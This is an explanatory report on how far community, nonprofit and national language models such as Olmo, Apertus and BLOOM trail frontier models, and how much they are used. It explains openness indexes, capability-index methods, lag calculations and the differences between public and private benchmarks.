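# How far community, nonprofit and national AI models lag the frontier, and how much they are used

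## The models in question and what is being measured

A large language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Nearly all of the well-known ones come from companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A smaller number are public-interest models, which are of three kinds: community models, made by volunteer or participatory projects; nonprofit models, made by nonprofit bodies; and national models, made by states or publicly funded consortia. How much these models matter depends largely on how many people use them and how far they trail the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given date, whoever makes them.

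### Three developers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, makes the Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Ai2 releases what it calls the "model flow", which covers every stage, checkpoint, data point and software dependency behind the models. The institute's own researchers, some of whom also hold university posts, choose the training data and the behaviour they train for. Outsiders have no vote on those choices, but they can inspect them afterwards and make different ones on their own copy.

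The Swiss example is Apertus, which two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and train on its Alps machine. CSCS (2026) names three leads, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. The Swiss AI Initiative oversees the project, and Jaggi was on its steering committee at the launch, according to the telecom company Swisscom (2025). As *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes, the developers set out the model's values in a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, on matters such as preventing harm, collective decision-making and human control. They then surveyed 163 Swiss residents on whether chatbots should follow each article, and on average 97.3% of those who took a side said yes. This is weaker support for a Swiss mandate than the percentage suggests, because respondents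 rated and ranked articles that the team had already written, and few people anywhere would object to accurate answers or a courteous tone. The survey also had no respondents from other countries, so it cannot show that the values are Swiss in particular. The team planned to open the charter to wider participation. Renamed the Apertus Charter, it also guides version 1.5 of the model, which is dated to July 2026 in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) by Public AI, which runs the service that offers Apertus internationally.

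BigScience, the best-known participatory project, has ended. It started in January 2021 as a request for computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, according to *BigScience* (2022). From May 2021 to July 2022, more than 1,000 volunteer researchers built BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Over 1,200 people registered, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Working groups dealt with questions including data governance and the evaluation of bias, and participants drafted an Ethical Charter together. *Stronger Together* (2023) traces how the charter's values shaped the model's licence and its model card, the public description of what a model can and cannot do. The volunteers therefore had a real say over data and values, but less over computing resources and coordination. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues,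 2025), the French state's supercomputing agency, GENCI, awarded the machine time, and Hugging Face, the company that hosts the main public library of AI models, coordinated the work. Members still collaborate, though less intensely than before, according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023). Linåker and colleagues also describe newer projects, including Marin, an "open lab" where anyone can follow the research from its first day and where contributors propose changes and review one another's code in public.

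### Governance, openness and origin

The phrase "open model" tends to blur three separate questions: who governs a model, how much of it outsiders can obtain, and whether its makers trained it from scratch.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but that doesn't give them a part in making it. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, for example, but only DeepSeek decides what goes into them. Most open language models follow what Linåker and colleagues call a "develop-then-release" pattern, with little outside collaboration before the weights are released. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects and found governance ranging from centralised company control to decentralised grassroots work.

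A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. With the weights alone, a user can run the model and train it further but cannot find out what data its developers trained it on. Developers have an interest in obscuring this distinction. Linåker and colleagues discuss "openwashing", the practice of marketing a model as "open source" when its licence is restrictive.

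Models also differ in origin. Some are trained from scratch, while others are adapted by further training someone else's model, which costs far less. On the website of the European Open Source AI Index, a database of open models, Kalra (2025) lists each model with its base model, and the list shows that this difference does not follow the type of developer. Ai2 trained Olmo from scratch, according to the Index's *OLMo* page, but built its Tülu model on Meta's Llama 3.1. BigScience trained BLOOM from scratch but built mT0 on Google's mT5. Some national models are also adapted from foreign ones, as the case histories describe.

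| Model | Who governs it | What outsiders can obtain | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Ai2, nonprofit | weights, data, code | from scratch |
| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, public bodies | weights, data, code | from scratch |
| Tülu 3 405B | Ai2, nonprofit | weights and Ai2's added data, but not Meta's original data | adapted from Llama 3.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek, company | weights and an account of the method | further training of DeepSeek's own base model |
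| Llama Nemotron | NVIDIA, company | weights and NVIDIA's added data, but not Meta's original data | adapted from Llama 3.3 |

A model trained from scratch can still rely on other developers' models later in training. For questions on which people disagree morally or politically, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score candidate answers from 1 to 9 for how well they fit the Swiss charter. They then used the scores to train Apertus. For uncontroversial questions, they used a scoring model that another developer had built on Llama.

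These distinctions affect how to read the most often quoted figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A public-interest model can affect that average only if it is among the best open-weight models of its day. The strong open-weight entries in Epoch AI's data include models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and from OpenAI. The four-month figure may well be accurate, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it about Olmo or Apertus. Research on adoption also focuses on the leading models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) measures how widely developers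 take up the leading open language models, and its main findings include the growing lead of Alibaba's Qwen models and the stagnation of Meta's Llama.

### Lag and score gap

The lag in months is the time between a model's release and the date on which some frontier model first reached the same score. The score gap is the difference in points between a model and the best model available on the same day. An invented benchmark shows how the two measures can diverge.

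| Month | Best score of any model so far | New community model |
|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | |
| April | 46 | |
| July | 52 | |
| October | 58 | |
| December | 58 | 46 |

The community model comes out in December with 46 points. A frontier model first reached 46 in April, so the lag is eight months. The best model in December has 58 points, so the score gap is 12. On a graph of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance from the new model back to the frontier line, and the score gap is the vertical distance up to it. If a company had released a model with 70 points in November, the score gap would double to 24. If the frontier had instead stayed at 52 from July on, the score gap would shrink to 6. The lag would still be eight months in both cases.

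Real models show the same thing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the score of an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier, but scored 9 points below the best closed model. That comparison is only with proprietary models, whereas the definition above includes any frontier model, whoever made it. A model's lag is also fixed at release, while its score gap widens whenever the frontier advances, so a person using a two-year-old national model today is much further from the frontier than its lag at release suggests.

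### The most open models and the most capable

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced an Openness Index in December 2025 because a label based on weights alone leaves out most of what outsiders might want to know. A model can earn up to 18 points, which the company rescales to 100. Availability is worth six points, with up to three for weights that anyone can download and up to three for a licence that permits commercial use without attribution or other limits. Transparency is worth twelve, with six for the training data and six for the method and code. The training data score is an average over pre-training, the long first stage on raw text, and post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave in a certain way.

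In the ranking by Artificial Analysis, Olmo 3, Olmo 3.1, Apertus and the Institute of Foundation Models' K2 models share the highest score, 89 out of 100. Each earns 16 of the 18 points and loses the other two because the licences on its data require attribution. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast have the lowest score, 6.

None of the models at 89 has a score on the current version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of capability benchmarks. The company's pages on Olmo 3.1 32B Think and Apertus 70B Instruct both carry the note "No publicly available API", meaning that it lists no public service through which a program can send the model questions. Some sites that republish test results still list older scores. LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* page gives 13.9, and CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* page gives 7.7. Neither site names the version of the index,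 and scores from different versions are not comparable. If both come from version 4.0, which is likely but not certain, they can be compared with the 51 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the top score that *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives for that version. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 one day before Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 32B Think, so Olmo's gap at release would be about 37 points.

The rubric measures disclosure and licensing. The organisations that disclose most also build smaller models with far less computing power, which alone could account for a large gap in capability, so the gap does not show that publishing data makes a model weaker. Openness also does not rise consistently with public-interest governance. The next model in the ranking, with a score of 83, comes from NVIDIA, a company worth trillions of dollars.

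### Use, and why it matters

Usage share is the part of all use that goes to a model or group of models, and it is only meaningful if the unit is named. The unit can be downloaded copies of the weights, tokens processed by a service, users, or firms. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, in which providers measure traffic. A share of firms counts a company that tried a model once the same as one that relies on it. Researchers also count derivatives, which are published models built on another published model, whether adapted or only compressed to fit a smaller computer.

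How much Apertus appears to be used depends on the unit of measurement. According to CSCS, the Canton of Ticino uses it to run an in-house translation service for sensitive government documents, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, hosts it locally to prepare political news. A single download can serve a whole newsroom for a year without any of the text it processes appearing in a public service's records. Researchers at EPFL used Apertus as one of the foundations of MeditronFO, a framework for medical language models, and that use would be counted, if at all, among derivatives. Schlag told CSCS that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", so he would not consider a low share of tokens a failure in itself.

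How much public-interest models are used matters to the hope that they will spread control over the values in AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between blockchain and AI, treats the choice of a model's values as a normative problem that calls for input from varied stakeholders, and low-level network design as a technical matter ill-suited to a community vote. If many developers govern themselves and each chooses its own models' values, no single company or government can choose for everyone, an arrangement political theorists call polycentric. But a developer's charter changes the value environment, the range of values and norms people meet in the AI systems they use, only through use. Two hundred projects with two hundred charters would barely change it if nearly everyone kept using the same four commercial chatbots. The question is whether small, self-governing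 developers reach enough people, directly or through models others build on theirs, to change which values people meet, or whether computing costs and dependence on funders keep them at the margin.

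## Benchmark indexes: how a lag in months is calculated

A lag is easy to calculate when every model has taken the same test, as in the invented example of the community model released in December. Real benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough for every model to take the same one. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer differ. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three sets of competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is far stronger on other tests, scored between 96.4% and 100%.

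Calculating a lag in months requires a score that stays comparable over several years and a rule for deciding when one model has matched another. Analysts have chosen different scores and rules, and their estimates of the lag for the leading open-weight models range from about two months to about ten.

### From many benchmarks to one score

The usual method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each student a capability and each question a difficulty, and calculates the chance of a correct answer from the two. In the simplest version, which CAISI applies to AI models, a model with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty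 equals its capability.

This method can compare models that took different benchmarks. Suppose an older model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. The logarithm of its odds of success is 2.2 on the easy benchmark and 0 on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 2.2 units more difficult. A newer model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, where the logarithm of the odds is 1. The newer model is therefore one unit more capable, and its predicted score on the easy benchmark is 96%. With more models and benchmarks, these comparisons never agree perfectly, so software estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI's calculation in July 2026 used 35 models and 15 benchmarks.

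The Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It combines item response theory with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values along with each score, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability, which can differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that when α is high, a little extra capability raises the score a lot, and the benchmark is likely to saturate quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same statistical model to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations.

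These scores have no natural unit, so each index sets its own scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Points on the two scales are not comparable, but lags on both are measured in months, which is one reason to prefer lags for comparing estimates.

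One objection to the scores themselves comes from *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which likens the ECI to IQ. The modelling assumptions behind IQ determine the size of a point, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. This is a serious problem for the score gap but much less of one for the lag, which depends only on the order of the scores and on the release dates. Stretching the upper half of the scale could turn an 8-point gap into a 12-point gap without changing any lag.

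The order is also open to doubt because it assumes that capability has a single dimension. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, and fits four separate skills instead of one. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, similarly argues that the Artificial Analysis index compresses too many weaknesses and error bars into a single number. A model can be ahead in one skill and behind in another, but a single score ranks it by averaging over whichever benchmarks the index includes.

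### From two scores to a lag

Before it built the index, Epoch AI used a different method and put open models about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of 3 months and a gap of about 7 ECI points for the period since January 2023. Because the method changed, the drop from a year to 3 months is not evidence that open models caught up. The May 2026 estimate of 4 months and 8 points, quoted earlier, covers 1 January to 28 May 2026, and the 90% confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points.

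The table that Epoch AI published with the May estimate is enough to calculate a lag by hand, by matching a model with the first one to exceed its score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60. The first model above that was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.45, so Kimi K2.6 has a lag of five months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.94. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.00, which is just below Kimi K2.6 but above GLM-5.1, so GLM-5.1 has a lag of eight months. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, an independent chart from June 2026, plots leading open-weight models using the same kind of simple match.

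The two models are 1.66 points apart, and their lags differ by three months because the best score rises in steps. After GPT-5 came out, more than three months went by before Gemini 3 Pro raised that score substantially. GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5, so its lag includes all of that time.

Epoch AI re-estimates the index whenever new results come in. In its September 2026 table, GLM-5.1 has 150.85 points, above GPT-5 and also GPT-5 Pro, which has 150.29. The first model to match GLM-5.1 is now Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag is 4.6 months. A revision of less than one point shortened the lag by more than three months, although GLM-5.1 itself had not changed. Older models have moved further. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, had 134.84 points in the October 2025 table and 140.60 in the May 2026 one, which shortens its lag from ten months to just under seven. The October 2025 table scored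 each setting of a model separately, while the later ones give each model a single score, which may explain part of the change.

The confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion. In the May table, the 90% interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28. At the bottom, the first match is GPT-5 and the lag is more than eight months. At the top, Kimi K2.6 would have been the most capable model in the world on the day of its release, with no lag. The interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.55 to 157.07. At the top, the first match is GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, and the lag is about one month.

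Those ranges overstate the uncertainty, however. Nearly all the intervals in the May table, including the one for GPT-5, extend much further above the score than below it, which suggests that much of the error is shared by all the scores. If every score moves up together, the order of the models and the lags stay the same. The September intervals are narrower. The one for Kimi K2.6 runs from 149.37 to 152.57, which gives a lag of 5 to 8.5 months if the other models' scores stay fixed.

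### Epoch AI's rule, and why it gives four months

The two lags worked out by hand from the May table, five and eight months, are longer than Epoch AI's average of four, mostly because of its rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI designed this rule to deal with shared error. Using a method called the bootstrap, it repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refits the whole index each time. If the open model is ahead of an earlier frontier model in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up.

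This is a generous test, since a model can pass it while scoring lower than its rival in 95% of the samples. Kimi K2.6 is 1.85 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. If that difference is too small to be significant, the lag is counted from 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and is 4.3 months at release. If those two models aren't significantly better either, the lag is counted from 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 were released, and is 2.4 months. The published scores and intervals are not enough to tell which case applies, because that depends on how the scores of each pair of models vary together across the samples.

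Epoch AI also averages over days instead of over releases, which pushes the lag in the other direction. For each day in the period it takes the best open-weight model available and counts the time since the frontier was last at that level. A model that stays the best open one for two months therefore gets a longer lag every day until a better one replaces it. Without the 5% rule, using the plain scores from the May table, the calculation looks like this:

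| Best open-weight model | ECI | Days in the lead, 2026 | First frontier model above it | Average lag over those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.46 | 1–26 January | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 9.0 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.22 | 27 January–6 April | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 6.8 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 149.94 | 7–19 April | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.2 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 20 April–28 May | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.7 months |

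Weighted by days, the average lag is 7.0 months. Epoch AI reports that its estimate would rise from four months to six if it required the open model to score strictly higher. Nothing Epoch AI published with the estimate explains the remaining month between six and seven. The scores and dates seem to be the right ones, because the same daily calculation gives an average score gap of 8.1 points, which agrees with Epoch AI's 8.

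The pace of the frontier provides a rough check on these estimates. According to Epoch AI's September data, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress. This fits the stricter rule much better than it fits four months, the time since the last frontier model that Epoch AI cannot statistically distinguish from the best open one. Six or seven months better describes the lag, as defined earlier, in early 2026.

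### The same models on other tests

The series by yaroslavvb applies a simple first match to a different index, version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It keeps the 23 of 324 open models that scored higher than every earlier open model, and counts the months between each one and the earliest proprietary model that scored at least as high. The longest lag is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The shortest is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 lags by 3.4 months.

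The series appears to show the lag shrinking steadily, but yaroslavvb warns that the index uses today's hard tests for every model, so models from 2023 all score low and their order is noisy. The ECI gives different lags at both ends of the series. In Epoch AI's September table, DeepSeek V3 is almost seven points above Claude 3 Opus, and the first model to match it was o1-mini, from September 2024, so its lag is about three and a half months. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 149.24 points, slightly below GPT-5, and its lag is eight and a half months. Between these two models, the lag more than doubles on the ECI but falls sharply on the other index.

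Government testers have estimated lags closer to the ECI's. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI found GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. CAISI doesn't use a 5% rule. It places models on one scale and looks for the frontier model nearest in capability, which is a looser standard than a first match, although the two give nearly the same answer here.

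*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lag only in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and CAISI's separate cyber tests also matched the two models. The second is a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. The main one has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude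 Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence, because there are few of them and a model may stall for reasons other than a lack of cyber skill. The lags on narrow tasks are also inexact. AISI matches DeepSeek V4 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5, which makes the lag five months. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 465*, places the same result between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If it was nearer to GPT-5, the lag would be more than eight months.

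| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, first match by yaroslavvb | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | about 6 months | about 8 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | just under 7 months | more than 7 months |
| ECI, first match in the September 2026 table | 6.9 months | 8.5 months |

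The choice of test can change a single model's lag by a factor of two or even four. This effect is larger than any trend over time that these sources report for 2025 and 2026, so a claim such as "the gap has halved" is hard to assess unless the same tester made both measurements. AISI made both measurements for its comparison with 2025, but it says the result cannot predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps at the frontier, those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

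Later estimates for particular skills are in the upper part of the range. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months on a cyber version of the ECI, where the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and about 7 months on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best closed and open models both improved quickly on the spatial reasoning test, and the top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag there means a large difference in ability.

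Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is an extreme example of how much a model's measured lag depends on the skill tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted its release with earlier estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, and reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces) on the ranking site Arena. It scored 157.33 on the ECI, a level GPT-5.4 Pro had passed 4.4 months earlier, and was about 5 points below the best model at the time. In a joint test of cyber skills, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models.

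### Why private tests give longer lags

A benchmark is public if anyone can read its questions, and private if the people who run it don't release them. In a May 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks, Ihle (2026) found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The analysis measures lag on each benchmark separately instead of using a combined index. It divides each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them in January 2025, so each of these crossings counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The 17 benchmarks produced about 110 such measurements.

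On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since. The two sets have no benchmark in common, so their agreement makes the trend more believable. The size of the lag is less certain. Not every benchmark tested every important model, so someone had to judge whether a missing model would have crossed a threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the human analysts overruled some of them. The first model to cross a threshold also often does so partly by luck, which helps closed models if a benchmark tests more of them. The method leaves out thresholds that only closed models have crossed so far, because the lag on those is not yet known.

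Training on public tests is the most obvious reason for the difference. Developers may accidentally leave benchmark questions in their training data, or choose between versions of a model by their scores on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI considers the second practice a plausible reason why open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, and says that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low. Interconnects, which follows the Chinese laboratories closely, thinks they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US companies do, but that it would be naive to attribute their results to that alone. It says open models are very far behind on WeirdML, Ihle's test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

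CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes a direct comparison between two software tests. SWE-Bench Verified is a public set of real software problems, and PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
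| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public test and about five times those of GLM-5.2 on the private one, PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI describes as "uncontaminated". The tests also differ in their tasks, since models port whole programs in PortBench and fix reported bugs in the public test. Separating the effect of secrecy from that of the task would require public and private versions of the same test.

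Distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one, could produce the same pattern without any training on test questions. The new model learns how the stronger one handles the tasks that the new model's developers chose, which are likely to resemble those in public benchmarks. It has less to copy on unfamiliar problems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on the hardest cyber tasks. That is a reasonable guess, but the results would look much the same if Moonshot had spent less on training for cyber tasks.

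Faulty hosting would make the lag on private tests look longer. People who run a private test don't want to send their questions to the model's developer, who could then train on them. For open-weight models, they often use another company that hosts the weights and promises to keep no data. Such companies sometimes set the model up badly, and the loss in quality can be hard to notice. Ihle lists WeirdML, Epoch AI's FrontierMath and METR's tests of how long a task AI systems can complete among those that use outside hosts for this reason.

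CAISI avoided the problem by running GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, and it checked the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. It still found an overall lag of six months and the large difference on PortBench, so bad hosting cannot fully explain them. CAISI also reported that its mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so small choices in testing can change scores noticeably.

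Two of the private tests may overstate the lag, as faulty hosting can. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles has exposed them to closed models through those models' public services. Either could have raised the closed models' scores. Public tests, however, miss frontier models that companies haven't released, which Epoch AI gives as a further reason why its estimate may be too low. The lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests is probably the better guide for a task that a developer hasn't prepared for, and Ihle suspects that the lag on real work is longer still.

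### How far these figures apply to public-interest models

The leading open-weight models come from companies, not public-interest developers. Epoch AI's May table lists BLOOM, but without an ECI score.

The lags of the leading open-weight models are a lower limit for those of public-interest models. If two models come out on the same day and one scores lower on the same test, the frontier reached the lower score no later than the higher one, so the weaker model's lag is at least as long. It can be much longer. If a public consortium had released a model with 146 ECI points on 20 April 2026, the same day as Kimi K2.6, that model would have been less than six points behind Kimi K2.6. But the frontier had passed 146 points with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, so the consortium's model would have had a lag of twelve months, compared with five for Kimi K2.6.

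The limit holds only when the models share a test and a release date. A national model could do better than Kimi K2.6 on a test in its own language, and the limit would not apply there. Epoch AI's figure of four months is a poor choice for the limit because its rule about ties is lenient. Measured by first match on the ECI, the leading open-weight releases of April 2026 were five to eight months behind, and a public-interest model released that month with a lower score would have been further behind.

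## Test results for nonprofit, community and national models

Neither Epoch AI nor Artificial Analysis publishes a series showing how far public-interest models lag the frontier, and most of these models have no ECI score. Epoch AI's May 2026 table has no score for Apertus, any version of Olmo, the K2 models, Europe's EuroLLM, Singapore's SEA-LION or the Korean and Indian national models. It lists Ai2's OLMo 2 13B and Tülu 3 70B but leaves their scores blank. The lag for any of these models therefore has to be calculated by hand from partial evidence, and the estimates here for Olmo 3.1 and Apertus have wide ranges.

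### Older models that have an ECI score

A few older public-interest models have scores. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body funded by the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models. BigCode, an open collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, made StarCoder 2, which writes code. The lags are based on the first matching scores in Epoch AI's May table.

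| Model | Released | ECI | Earliest scored model at that level | Lag at release | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 111.09 | GPT-4, March 2023 | at least 5.8 months | 15 points |
| StarCoder 2 15B | February 2024 | 104.48 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | at least 12 months | 23 points |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 109.09 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | at least 14.5 months | 19 points |

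These lags are minimums because the table has no score for the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2022. A version from June 2023 scores 112.90, so the earlier one may already have reached Falcon-180B's level. In that case Falcon-180B lagged by about nine months and Falcon 2 by about 17.

Falcon 2 has 11 billion parameters and its predecessor, Falcon-180B, has 180 billion, so the two differ too much in size for their lags to show a trend. Meta's Llama 2 70B came out seven weeks before Falcon-180B and scored two points higher, even though it has fewer than half as many parameters. StarCoder 2 is at a disadvantage because the ECI measures general capability and BigCode built the model for programming.

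### Artificial Analysis scores and their versions

For newer models, the scores in circulation come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, usually without a version number. Design for Online, a site that ranks AI models, lists a score of 10.6 on its page *OLMo 2 32B* (2026) and 12.1 for Olmo 3 32B Think on its *AllenAI* page. *Olmo 3.1 32B Think*, a page from Opper, a company that passes requests on to many models, gives that model 7.1 on a "previous version" of the index. The LLMBase score quoted earlier is 13.9.

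| Model | Score | Index version named | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 10.6 | none | Design for Online |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 12.1 | none | Design for Online |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 13.9 | none | LLMBase |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 7.1 | "previous version" | Opper |
| Apertus 70B Instruct | 7.7 | none | CloudPrice |

Olmo 3.1 scores 13.9 on one scale and 7.1 on the other, although the model has not changed, which makes the score for Apertus hard to interpret. Apertus is far behind Olmo 3.1 on the first scale and slightly ahead on the second. It is more likely to be far behind, because in the Apertus team's own tests it usually scored below OLMo 2 32B, the oldest of the three Olmo models in the table.

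Scores on the individual tests also put Apertus well behind. CloudPrice rounds to the nearest 10%, so its figures for Apertus are approximate.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Apertus 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 59.1% | about 30% |
| IFBench (following detailed instructions) | 66.0% | about 30% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 29.3% | about 10% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (multi-step tasks on a computer) | 0% | 0% |
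| Long-context reasoning | 0% | 0% |

Apertus scored only slightly better than chance on GPQA, where each question has four answer choices and guessing would score about 25%. Olmo 3.1 did much better than Apertus on science questions and at following instructions, but neither model completed any of the hard computer tasks.

### Why small developers drop out of the indexes

Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0 of its index, which uses nine tests, many of them long tasks of the kind on which Olmo 3.1 scored zero. Olmo 3.1 has not been run on the new tests because no public API serves it, so it has no version 5.0 score.

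Anyone can download Olmo's weights, but people can use the model through an API only if a company hosts it. One apparently did for a while, since Design for Online's *AllenAI* (2026) page for Olmo 3.1, assessed in May, lists a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and a speed of 105 tokens per second. If that service has since closed, the model lost its place on the index even though its performance had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *Olmo 3 32B Think* page marks the older Olmo 3 as "deprecated" and suggests using Olmo 3.1, which no public service offers.

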